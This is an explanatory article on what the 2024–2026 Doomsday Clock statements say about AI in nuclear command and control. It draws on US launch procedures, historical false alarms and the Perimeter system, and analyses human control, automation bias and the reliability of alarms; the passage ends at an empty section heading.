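# The Doomsday Clock statements on artificial intelligence and human control of nuclear launch decisions

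## The Doomsday Clock and how a nuclear launch is decided

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, an American nonprofit that publishes a magazine and website, uses the Doomsday Clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to a man-made catastrophe, represented by midnight. Every January a panel of experts announces the time and publishes a statement explaining it. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 statements all list artificial intelligence (AI) in the control of nuclear weapons among the dangers. Judging that warning requires knowing how a government decides to fire nuclear weapons, how many minutes it has, and how much of the work computers already do.

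Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and a group of University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. The Bulletin introduced the Doomsday Clock in 1947, setting it at seven minutes to midnight. In January 2026 the Bulletin set it at 85 seconds, the closest to midnight yet (*It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

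For the first quarter-century, Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, set the clock after talking to advisers. When he died in 1973, the job passed to a board, as the Bulletin's president explained to The Walrus in *The Doomsday Clock*. The Science and Security Board now sets the clock, and its members specialise in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies. It took its present form in 2008, according to the Bulletin's *Science and Security Board* page, and it consults a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The members ask whether humanity is safer or in more danger than in earlier years, then agree on a time without using a formula. The Bulletin compares this to a doctor's diagnosis, which draws on test results and also on things that are harder to quantify.

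The Doomsday Clock did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which makes it hard to read as a gauge of danger. It had stood at seven minutes to midnight since 1960 and stayed there until October 1963, when it went back to twelve minutes after a treaty banned nuclear tests above ground. For a writer at ClearanceJobs, an American security news site, the Clock stops being useful when it fails to register the crisis. An essay in UnHerd notes that President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war during the crisis at between one in three and even, yet the Clock stood at seven minutes then and at 100 seconds in 2020.

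The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists itself calls the crisis a near-catastrophe in its list of past settings. It responds to critics who call the Clock a scare tactic with a political agenda by saying that the survival of the species is not a political agenda. The board's chair, Daniel Holz, says in a press release by Dombovari (2025), *Doomsday Clock set at 89 seconds to midnight*, that the aim is to start a global conversation. That is a fair defence of the Clock as a way of getting attention, but it doesn't address the objection about measurement. The 85-second setting is one panel's judgement of how this year compares with earlier ones, across climate and biology as well as nuclear weapons, so nobody can derive a probability of nuclear war from it.

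### The launch sequence

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications a country uses to detect an attack and to order the use of its nuclear weapons, release them or withhold them. In the United States, this system serves the president alone. According to the Congressional Research Service, which does research for Congress, the president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation than to refusal.

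The process leading to a retaliatory launch begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs the nuclear forces; and the command centre at the Pentagon. Radars then search for the missile. The main warning radars have a range of about 3,000 miles and could detect an intercontinental missile some ten minutes after launch, according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The military wants both kinds of sensor because they rely on different physics, so whatever causes an error in one should not affect the other.

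Officers at NORAD and Strategic Command next say how confident they are that the attack is real. If the threat still appears real, they bring progressively more senior people into an emergency conference. The president normally joins last, but in a massive surprise attack would probably be brought in immediately.

The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president on the options, which planners have already set out in a "black book". A military aide carries the book in a briefcase called the "football". Blair (2018) writes in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that this briefing may shrink to thirty seconds, after which the president may have six minutes or less to decide. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say the president would have under ten minutes. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis subtracts the time officers need to rule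 out a false alarm and arrives at two to three minutes at best. These estimates all assume a thirty-minute missile flight but differ on how much of that time warning and execution take.

To give an order, the president reads a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves that the caller is the president but does not arm any weapons. The Pentagon command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle allows one minute for this step, and Blair allows a couple of minutes.

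Crews check the message against codes in their own safes. In the silo fields, five crews of two officers oversee each squadron of fifty missiles. Two crews turning their keys can launch the missiles even if the other six officers refuse. Checking the message and launching takes silo crews about two minutes. Submarine crews need twelve minutes according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, or about fifteen according to Blair. Nobody can recall a missile once it has launched.

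| Step | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a submarine near the US coast |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight time | About 30 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Almost at once |
| Radar confirms it | About 10 minutes after launch | Within minutes of launch |
| Officers assess and alert the president | Minutes after launch, at the earliest | The same, with less room for doubt |
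| The president decides | From 2–3 minutes to just under 10 | Whatever remains of the 15 |
| Pentagon authenticates and sends the order | 1–2 minutes | 1–2 minutes |
| US crews fire | About 2 minutes (silos), 12–15 (submarines) | The same |

The right-hand column is also the harder case because missiles from submarines could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts that the rest of the sequence depends on.

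These deadlines apply only if the president wants to launch before the warheads land. The Institute for Defense Analyses points out that a president can always wait for more information, though in some circumstances waiting may leave the country worse off. American submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike and could retaliate later. The pressure to launch quickly comes mainly from the silos, which an attacker can target, and from plans built around saving them. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2019) show that the Carter and Reagan administrations wrote launch on warning and launch under attack into the war plan. Blair describes the effect as "jamming" the president, because everyone below follows a checklist and expects a quick yes. Defenders of the prompt option answer that it adds a choice without removing any, and that no president would read an ambiguous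 signal as an all-out attack. They are formally right about the choice, but Blair's claim is about how the conversation would actually go, and the only evidence for that comes from exercises.

A president may also order the first use of nuclear weapons, when no attack is under way. The codes and crews are the same, but there is no deadline, so officers have time to ask why the order is being given.

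Computers already do much of the work before the president gives an order. They compare each heat signature with those of earlier launches, merge the satellite and radar tracks, carry messages between command posts, and aim a silo missile when its crew enters a plan number. AI could most easily be added at the same points. It might classify a signature, score the likelihood that an attack is real, or draft and rank new strike options when those in the black book do not fit, as planners and lawyers do now. All of these are decision support, meaning systems that gather, filter or rank information for a human who decides, as distinct from a machine that issues the order itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) quotes the US government's 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop", so that no critical step goes ahead without a person. It also quotes General Anthony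 Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who expected AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The two statements are compatible, and together they allow extensive use of AI in the minutes before the decision.

### Authority given in advance

Presidents have not always kept the decision to themselves. President Truman reserved it for himself in August 1945 to stop further atomic bombing of Japan, and in 1948 he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use the bomb. President Eisenhower loosened this rule after the Soviet Union acquired the bomb. The United States had almost no early warning and no fast way to send an order, so a surprise attack might have left commanders waiting for orders that never came.

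According to Knight-Boyle, Eisenhower authorised air-defence forces in April 1956 to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. Wider instructions, which he approved in 1959, let certain commanders answer a major attack with nuclear weapons if they had no time or no way to reach the president. Eisenhower worried about the latitude this gave them and helped draft the instructions. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned the new president that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions in place.

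From 1957 to 1968, a set of standing orders codenamed Furtherance called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even if China had no part in it. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers unanimously urged changes, and Johnson removed much of the automatic element. Later presidents continued to reduce delegated authority. The last formal delegation, which let NORAD's commander use low-yield weapons in air defence under strict conditions, seems to have lapsed in 1992. Submarine crews who had lost contact with Washington remained physically able to fire until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting coded locks. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually concluded that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better radars and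 communications helped by removing the original reason for delegating.

Soviet planners also feared that a strike on the leadership would leave nobody to give the launch order, and in the 1980s they built a more automated solution called Perimeter, nicknamed "Dead Hand". According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), it monitored for certain conditions, such as a loss of contact with political and military leaders together with nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If these conditions were met, a few officers deep in a bunker could launch special rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

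On that account Perimeter was semi-automatic: machines established that the conditions existed, and people in the bunker had to act before machines passed on the order. It is much less clear whether those officers had any real freedom to refuse. When Blair learned of the system, he was uneasy that it put launch orders in the hands of a few people with so much automation around them. The Archive thought it might have been in service as late as the early 1990s and said that only Russian declassification could settle how it developed. The evidence therefore doesn't support the popular picture of a machine that would end the world unaided. Perimeter is still the nearest known precedent for delegating a launch to a machine, and Furtherance came close to delegating one through paper orders.

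### Three false alarms

Warning systems often produce doubtful signals. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the American system for the Senate, and their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), records 78 conferences in 1979 to evaluate a possible threat to North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. Only four events in 1979 and the first half of 1980 reached the next level, which brings in senior officers, and none reached the third, which brings in the president.

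The first of the three famous alarms came on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the Pentagon, its backup site and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and silo missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the Union of Concerned Scientists stresses that the pattern was just what the operators would have expected from a real attack. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews ran to their aircraft, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president aboard. Officers then checked the other warning systems and found no launches, so they stood the forces down. Software that simulated a Soviet attack, running as part of a test, had somehow got into the live display. Newspapers blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later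 conceded that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

Robert Gates, later defence secretary, describes a false alarm in which an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems showed no missiles. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blames exercise tapes, which fits the November date better.

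At about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's display also showed submarine-launched missiles. Staff at Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and the command posts' displays showed different attacks.

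The fault was in a 46-cent chip in the equipment that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages. Those messages normally reported zero missiles, and the chip was replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the error, which happened again and sent the crews back to their bombers.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had never been close to nuclear war, because the people in the system had correctly judged that the machine was wrong. Auditors at GAO, Congress's watchdog, told a committee in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both conclusions can be true. Nobody came near to ordering a launch, but crews had started their engines before anyone compared the computer's summary with the raw detections. The error was caught because a feed from the satellites and one of the radars reached Strategic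 Air Command directly, without passing through the faulty equipment, so the recipients of NORAD's warnings could see that the two disagreed. An AI system that merged every source into a single assessment, and left officers no separate view of the sensors, would remove that check.

Safeguards were weaker during the Soviet false alarm of September 1983. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a malfunction showed American missiles heading for the Soviet Union and credits a night officer who doubted the warning with preventing retaliation. That officer, Stanislav Petrov, later told interviewers that the satellite system had reported five missiles. He reported a malfunction because he had no confirmation from ground radar, did not trust the new system, and could not believe that the United States would start a war with so few missiles.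 He may not have stopped a launch alone, since his job was to pass the warning upward and others would have had to order the firing. But the reasoning was his own, and it rested partly on a guess about American strategy.

After the 1980 alarms, Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, told the president to expect more of them and to rely on "human safeguards". The political scientist Scott Sagan has objected that officers might have been jumpier if the same errors had occurred during a crisis or alongside a real Soviet missile test. That seems right, and September 1983 was already a tense month. In the recorded cases, people caught errors when they had a second source, or at least a reason to expect no attack. None of those cases involved an error on this scale at the height of a confrontation.

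The damage a false alarm can do also depends on whether a country keeps weapons ready to launch in response. Russia's position is similar to that of the United States, with US missiles less than thirty minutes away. China's position was long different. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) reported that the Chinese military had only recently begun to argue for putting nuclear weapons on alert for the first time and for building a system to detect incoming missiles. Without alert weapons or a detection system, a leader has no warning to act on and no reason to decide in ten minutes. That description is now a decade old, and China has since added warheads and launchers, so it is a poor guide to how China would handle an alarm today.

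## What the statements of 2024, 2025 and 2026 say

The Science and Security Board's annual Doomsday Clock announcement has a short main statement and longer sections on nuclear risk, climate, biology and technology. A sentence in the main statement can be blunter than the corresponding passage in the longer sections, and some requests appear in one part but not another. On AI and nuclear weapons, the board's warnings are much stronger than its requests.

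### Before 2024

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020), the board observed that militaries were using AI in command and control, and that research and experience had shown such systems to be vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. The board therefore called it "crucial" that nuclear command and control "remain firmly in the hands of human decision makers". None of the three main statements from 2024 to 2026 expresses this principle as directly.

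Yet the board did not include the principle in its 2020 recommendations. It asked Washington and Moscow to start talks on cyber warfare, missile defence, weapons in space, hypersonic missiles and battlefield nuclear weapons, but not on AI.

In the next two years the board worried about the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021), published three weeks after the attack on the US Capitol, asked President Biden to end that authority and to persuade other nuclear countries to set up similar barriers. The Bulletin's *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2022) repeated the request and recalled that the rioters had come close to Vice President Mike Pence and the backup nuclear "football". Neither statement warned about AI in nuclear command. In 2022 the board's concern about AI was China's use of it to watch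 Uyghurs.

In 2020, "human hands" meant keeping machines out of launch decisions, while in 2021 and 2022 the board thought no one person should have sole authority to launch. The main statements since 2024 have dropped the request about sole authority, so they don't specify how many people should share the decision that AI must not take over.

### 2024: a warning about control

On 23 January 2024 the board left the clock at 90 seconds to midnight. The main text of its statement, *A moment of historic danger* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), lists existing military uses of AI, such as surveillance and training, and calls lethal autonomous weapons, which find and destroy targets without human intervention, a particular concern. It then says that decisions to put AI in control of important physical systems, and of nuclear weapons in particular, "could indeed pose a direct existential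 threat to humanity".

The warning is about the danger of people deciding to give AI control of weapons. It doesn't obviously cover decision support, such as software that sorts satellite data for an officer at NORAD, because that software does not control a weapon.

In the technology section, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published with the main statement, the board reasons that AI can threaten people physically only through a link to devices that change the physical world. Its example is someone connecting "the metaphorical nuclear launch button to ChatGPT". The board writes that this would certainly endanger humanity, but that the threat "would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". It also mentions a laboratory where robots made new materials by working from the output of language models, so such models were already linked to physical equipment.

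In the section, the board then blames "bad human decisions" for putting AI in control of important systems. The main text omits "bad human" and adds "direct" and a reference to nuclear weapons. This shorter version therefore reads more like a warning about AI, while the longer one reads more like a warning about the people who put AI in control. In both, the board reports, without taking a side, that some experts fear AI as an existential risk in its own right and that others think this distracts from present harms.

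The board is right that the nuclear weapons, rather than the AI, would kill people. But that distinction is of limited use to a government deciding what to allow, because the weapons already exist and connecting them to a chatbot would change how likely they are to go off.

The request is much more general than the warning. As a "first step", the board wants the United States, China and Russia to begin "serious dialogue about each of the global threats outlined here", at the highest levels and without delay. The request covers AI in nuclear command only because it is one of the threats in the document, along with climate change, engineered pathogens and disinformation. The main statement's passage on nuclear dangers covers Ukraine, the arms race, Iran, North Korea and South Asia, and does not mention AI.

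The board did ask for more action on AI in general. It welcomed the European Union's proposed rules, an executive order by President Biden, an international declaration and a new UN advisory body, but called them "only tiny steps" and wanted "effective rules and norms". The technology section cites the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, backed by 28 countries, and a declaration on responsible military use of AI, backed by 51. According to that section, governments still had to agree on the fields, such as military uses, where common rules should apply, and then on what the rules should be and how to carry them out.

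### 2025: a question about decisions

The board moved the clock forward by one second on 28 January 2025. In the main text of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), the board reports that armed forces have used AI for targeting in Ukraine and the Middle East and that several countries are building it into their militaries. It writes that this raises questions about "the extent to which machines will be allowed to make military decisions", including decisions about using nuclear weapons. A year earlier, at the same point in the argument, the board had warned of an existential threat rather than raising questions.

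In the 2025 technology section, the board also expresses less concern about AI in general. In 2024 it reported that some experts considered existential risk from AI highly speculative. In 2025 the board itself calls the idea that large language models such as GPT-4 could be an existential threat on their own "highly speculative", but adds that the dangers will grow with each generation.

The same section is more concrete about nuclear command than anything in the 2024 statement. The board reports that the US military was asking contractors to put AI into its non-nuclear command systems. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision on nuclear use, but that AI might conceivably become part of the decision-support systems. Russia, "according to public statements", was planning to incorporate AI in its nuclear command and control.

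The Russian item is the most alarming of these and has the least support. The board names no official, document or system, and "incorporate" could cover anything from routing messages to choosing targets. The American item at least has an identifiable speaker. Neither is evidence that a government intends to let a machine order a launch.

The board makes a small but important change to the 2024 reasoning. It again argues that AI must be linked to something before it can do physical harm, but it now allows for two kinds of link, either to a device or "to decisions that humans make about that world". By this reasoning, a system that only advises a president can also be dangerous. The board also drops the launch-button example, which had led readers to think of direct control.

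Herb Lin, a board member who studies cyber policy at Stanford University, took up the same point at the launch. His remarks in Dombovari's press release follow the main statement closely, but he speaks of machines that "make or support" military decisions, while the statement mentions only making them. Lin then asks "how and when, if at all," AI should support a decision on nuclear weapons, even if a human always has the final word. The words "if at all" leave open the possibility of keeping AI out of nuclear decision support entirely, which none of the three main statements raises. Lin only asked the question, and the board did not turn it into a proposal.

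The board's request in 2025 was close to its request the year before. It asked the leaders of the United States, China and Russia to begin "good-faith discussions about the global threats outlined here". Those threats again include AI in nuclear command, but the request does not single it out. The biology section gives leaders five specific things to do, from sharing data on disease to dismantling weapons programmes, while the nuclear and technology sections have no such list.

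Ten weeks before the 2025 statement, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on a sentence about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Surprisingly, the board does not mention it in the main text, the nuclear section or the technology section. Timing cannot explain the omission, because the nuclear section links to a Pentagon report dated 18 December 2024, a month after Lima.

The 2025 statement could have included the Lima sentence in at least two places. Its technology section names only the European Union's AI Act and Biden's executive order as governments' first steps on AI, dropping the military declaration it cited in 2024. The nuclear section says the outgoing Biden administration "showed little willingness or capacity to pursue new efforts", and the only diplomacy it credits to China is a proposal that nuclear powers promise not to use the weapons first. The board may have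 thought the Lima sentence too slight to count as progress, but it does not explain the omission. A reader of the 2025 statement alone would not learn that Washington and Beijing had agreed on anything in this area.

### 2026: a subject for the talks

In 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight. Its main statement that year ends with four sets of actions that could reduce the danger. In the last, the Bulletin writes that the United States, Russia and China can hold talks, in pairs or with others, on "meaningful guidelines" for AI in their militaries, "particularly in nuclear command and control systems". Of the three main statements, this is the first to name AI in nuclear command as a subject for talks.

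It is also the only mention of AI in nuclear command in that year's main text. The paragraph on AI covers language models' errors, disinformation and President Trump's decision to revoke an earlier order on AI safety. It notes that all three countries are adding AI across their defence sectors "despite the potential dangers", but doesn't say what those dangers are in the nuclear case. Compared with 2024, the board's 2026 warning was less pointed and its request more specific.

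The request is still mild. The board writes that the three governments "can" hold such talks, and the talks would be about guidelines. Two items higher on the same list, it proposes "multilateral agreements and national regulations" for mirror life, hypothetical laboratory-made cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the normal controls on growth. The board also does not explain what would make a guideline on nuclear command meaningful. It might mean barring AI from some tasks, testing it before use, or telling the other side what a system does.

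The warning missing from the main text is in the technology section. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls AI for logistics and planning "relatively benign" there but says its use in command and control "may be problematic", above all in decisions to use weapons and in nuclear command. It repeats, almost word for word, the previous year's sentence about the head of Strategic Command, including the word "recently". It also adds a new warning that "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems" could be seriously dangerous even if a person takes part in every decision. A black-box system is one whose users can see the inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other.

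Here the board accepts that the arrangement could be dangerous even if a human makes the final decision. This partly answers Lin. The board implies that some use of AI in decision support may be tolerable, but doesn't say how much reliance is too much. Benign planning is also harder to distinguish from problematic command for nuclear weapons than for most other weapons. An AI planning tool that helped draft the options in the black book could shape the president's choice long before any alarm, even if it weren't part of the command system.

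The 2026 section on nuclear risk repeats none of this. In it, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists first asks the United States and Russia to keep to the central limits of New START, the expiring treaty on their long-range weapons, exchange data and begin negotiating on what follows. Second, it asks all nuclear adversaries to open talks on their doctrines, capabilities and plans, with channels for managing a crisis. Third, it asks countries with nuclear weapons to rule out explosive tests and support the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The second request could cover AI, since the talks could include plans to automate part of a command system, but the section mentions AI only in passing, as one more area where the powers are racing each other.

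### No treaty and no binding pledge

The main statements of 2024 and 2025 ask three governments to talk. They do not ask for a treaty on AI in nuclear command, any other binding pledge, or even a political promise to keep a human in the loop. The 2026 statement names a subject for the talks and guidelines as a possible result, but governments could adopt guidelines without taking on any legal obligation. Anyone who wants a ban on AI in launch decisions can cite the board's warnings in support, but not its requests.

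On AI in nuclear command, the board asked for something weaker than a treaty or a political statement, though it does not object to binding agreements in general and distinguishes them from weaker commitments. In 2020 it described international agreements with strong verification as "the most effective methods for addressing complex threats". In 2024 it called Biden's executive order on AI and dangerous biological materials useful but "not legally binding". In 2025 it reported that China had offered other nuclear powers a choice between a treaty and a political statement on no first use.

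It does not say why it asked only for talks. One plausible reason is its view, in the 2024 and 2025 technology sections, that governments had yet to settle which uses of AI any rules should cover. Another is the state of diplomacy. In the 2026 nuclear section it found "an almost complete absence of communication on strategic stability among nuclear adversaries", and if that is right, a serious conversation would itself be a change. But it is hard to tell when a request for talks has failed. The three governments could have met once in 2024, agreed on nothing, and still claimed to have started a dialogue.

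### How much of the Clock's movement is due to AI

The board sets one time for all the dangers together and does not say how much each contributes. The clock did not move in January 2024, when the board used its strongest language about AI and nuclear weapons. The board had moved it ten seconds a year earlier, in its words, "in large part because of Russian threats to use nuclear weapons" in Ukraine. Steve Fetter, a board member, said in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Doomsday Clock set at 90 seconds to midnight* (2023) that the war had challenged a nuclear order that took six decades to build.

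Dombovari lists nuclear weapons, the climate crisis, AI, infectious diseases and the conflicts in Ukraine and the Middle East as reasons for the clock's one-second move in 2025. In that year's statement, the board is concerned about AI's role in disinformation, new biological weapons and battlefield targeting as well as nuclear command, so nuclear command can account for only part of AI's contribution to the move.

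Yoon, reporting on the 2026 announcement, lists even more reasons for the four-second move: tensions between nuclear powers, failures on climate, disruptive technologies such as AI, and the rise of autocracy. The board itself blamed a "failure of leadership", meaning that governments had ignored its earlier warnings and become more aggressive and nationalistic. It gave a similar reason for the 20-second move in 2020, the largest of these moves. The board's firmest sentence on human control of nuclear weapons accompanied the 2020 move, but the board attributed the move to leaders dismantling the agreements and institutions that had kept older dangers in check.

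## What human control means and whether a human decision is enough

In 2026 the Science and Security Board warned that too much dependence on black-box systems could be dangerous even with a human in the decision loop. Whether this is right depends on what the human can do. A "human in the loop" means only that an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it. "Human control" is broader and means that people understand what a system does, can question it and can stop it. A system can therefore have a human in the loop without being under human control. Governments use the term "human control" without an agreed definition.

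### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Example | Does a rule that a human takes the final decision exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine launch | Software detects an attack and sends the launch order | Yes |
| Machine recommendation | Software proposes a strike, and the president approves or refuses | No |
| Machine filtering | Software selects the warning data that people see, and the president decides how to respond | No |
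| Background use | Software schedules missile repairs or helps to draft war plans | No |

Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow machine launch, though they have not formally renounced it. A government with no plan to build such a system gives up little by disavowing it. The Soviet Perimeter system might satisfy a rule against machine launch because it left the last step to a few officers in a bunker, although those officers weren't heads of government.

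When a machine recommends options, the president can still say no, but the options come from a different source. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) describes leaders with little time receiving a "menu" of countermoves from algorithms. The black book is also a menu, but planners and lawyers prepare it in peacetime, when colleagues can object. Kimball's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Association, 2026) adds that an algorithm's menu may neglect "creative, human-centered solutions". One such solution might be a telephone call to the other side.

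Machine filtering may leave people with less control than machine recommendation, because a president can reject a proposed strike but nobody can question a radar track that software discarded before it reached a screen. Some filtering already happens. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Background use is the least troubling of the four, unless it extends to drafting strike options.

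In a text that Kimball quotes, the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This wording covers more than a rule about "the final decision" would, because "informing" includes the filtering of warning data. But the promise leaves open how much involvement is enough, and an officer who glances at a merged display might satisfy it.

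### Could a president overrule the machine?

Critics of the final-decision rule argue that a president under attack would have only minutes to decide, would depend on the machine for information about the attack, and could not inspect its reasoning. They say the president might therefore defer to the machine, in which case the president would still make the decision but the machine's output would largely determine it. Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient" to prevent every kind of accident.

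Leaders already depended on machines to process warning data before AI, since nobody in the White House looks at raw heat signatures. Shanahan (2025), a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising a launch. Shanahan has also warned that using AI to combine different sources "may create false confidence" in the result. How serious this is depends on the system's design. A system could flag disagreements between satellites and radars instead of merging their data, but a rule that only requires a human to make the final decision permits either design.

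Nobody can work out in a few minutes how a large neural network turned sensor data into a probability of attack. A president can't inspect a general's reasoning either, but can ask the general where it is weak. A language model can answer such questions too, though its answers may not help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

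Opacity does the most harm, though, when people have nothing else to check the machine against. In June 1980, officers who did not know about the faulty chip still rejected the alarm because other evidence contradicted it.

### What an alarm is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows why even a very good warning system needs people who doubt it. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million, that the system detects 99% of real attacks, and that it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. The probability that an alarm is real is then:

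(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

Over a million days, the system would face one attack on average and raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be true.

Now suppose that AI cuts false alarms to a tenth, or one in 100,000 days. Over the million days there would be ten false alarms, and about 9% of all alarms would be true. Most would still be false, but officers would have less reason to expect that, because with one false alarm in about 270 years, most of them would never see one. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

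The better system may still be worth having. If leaders acted on one false alarm in a thousand before the improvement, they would have to act on more than one in a hundred afterwards for the total danger to rise. Their trust in the system might grow that much, but none of the experiments so far measures anything like that.

An independent check can help more than a better alarm. Suppose a radar confirms 99% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. If it confirms the satellite's alarm, the probability of a real attack rises from 1% to about 50%. This holds only if the radar's errors are independent of the satellite's, and running both through the same AI model could give them a shared source of error.

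The result also depends on the assumed chance of attack, which no sensor measures. If a crisis raised that chance to one in a thousand per day, the original alarm would be true about 91% of the time. Stanislav Petrov was judging this chance in 1983 when he guessed that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. A final human decision is worth most when the person has knowledge of this kind that the machine lacks.

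### Does AI give a president more time?

US Strategic Command says it wants AI to support human decisions. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its head, told a conference in Omaha that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and enable "faster and better decisions", according to Breaking Defense's *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (2024). Cotton said AI was needed partly because of an overwhelming flow of sensor data, and that it could give leaders more "decision space". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* also quotes him as saying "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

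Much of this was still an ambition at that point. Cotton admitted that the command had "a long way to go" in centralising its data, which sat in incompatible formats. 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons* criticised the military for relying on buzzwords without explaining how it would use the technology. By March 2026, in testimony that Kimball quotes, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, was telling Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". That mission covers far more than missile warning, so his statement doesn't show that AI now assesses attacks. Salem reports in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31* that at the command's 2026 symposium, Correll still listed AI among the things the Pentagon was integrating.

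The case for this kind of support is serious. Software can compare satellite and radar data faster than a room of officers, does not get tired, and could notice within seconds that two command posts were displaying different attacks. If it shortened the assessment by two minutes, a president with three minutes to decide would have five. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. At the Rome assembly on AI and nuclear war in July 2026, where Kimball spoke, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recorded the hope that AI could help prevent nuclear war by improving human decisions.

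Kimball argued that speed itself is a danger because AI lets a military process more information and operate at a higher tempo, which may endanger human oversight of "not only key decisions, but the plans that support them". The argument is incomplete for an incoming missile, which takes thirty minutes to arrive whatever software the defender uses. Faster analysis can then only add to the time left for a decision, provided that the procedure gives the saved minutes to the president.

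It is stronger for the conventional fighting that might precede a nuclear crisis, where both sides can choose to move faster. Kahn and colleagues describe how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, an AI targeting system, and twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days, and American forces struck thousands of targets in a short time. The military used at least some of the time it saved to carry out more strikes.

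Cotton's two aims therefore conflict, because "decision space" means time to think and "faster decisions" use up that time. Whether AI provides more time to think or speeds up decisions depends on procedure, and a rule about who makes the final decision does not set that procedure.

### Do people defer to machines?

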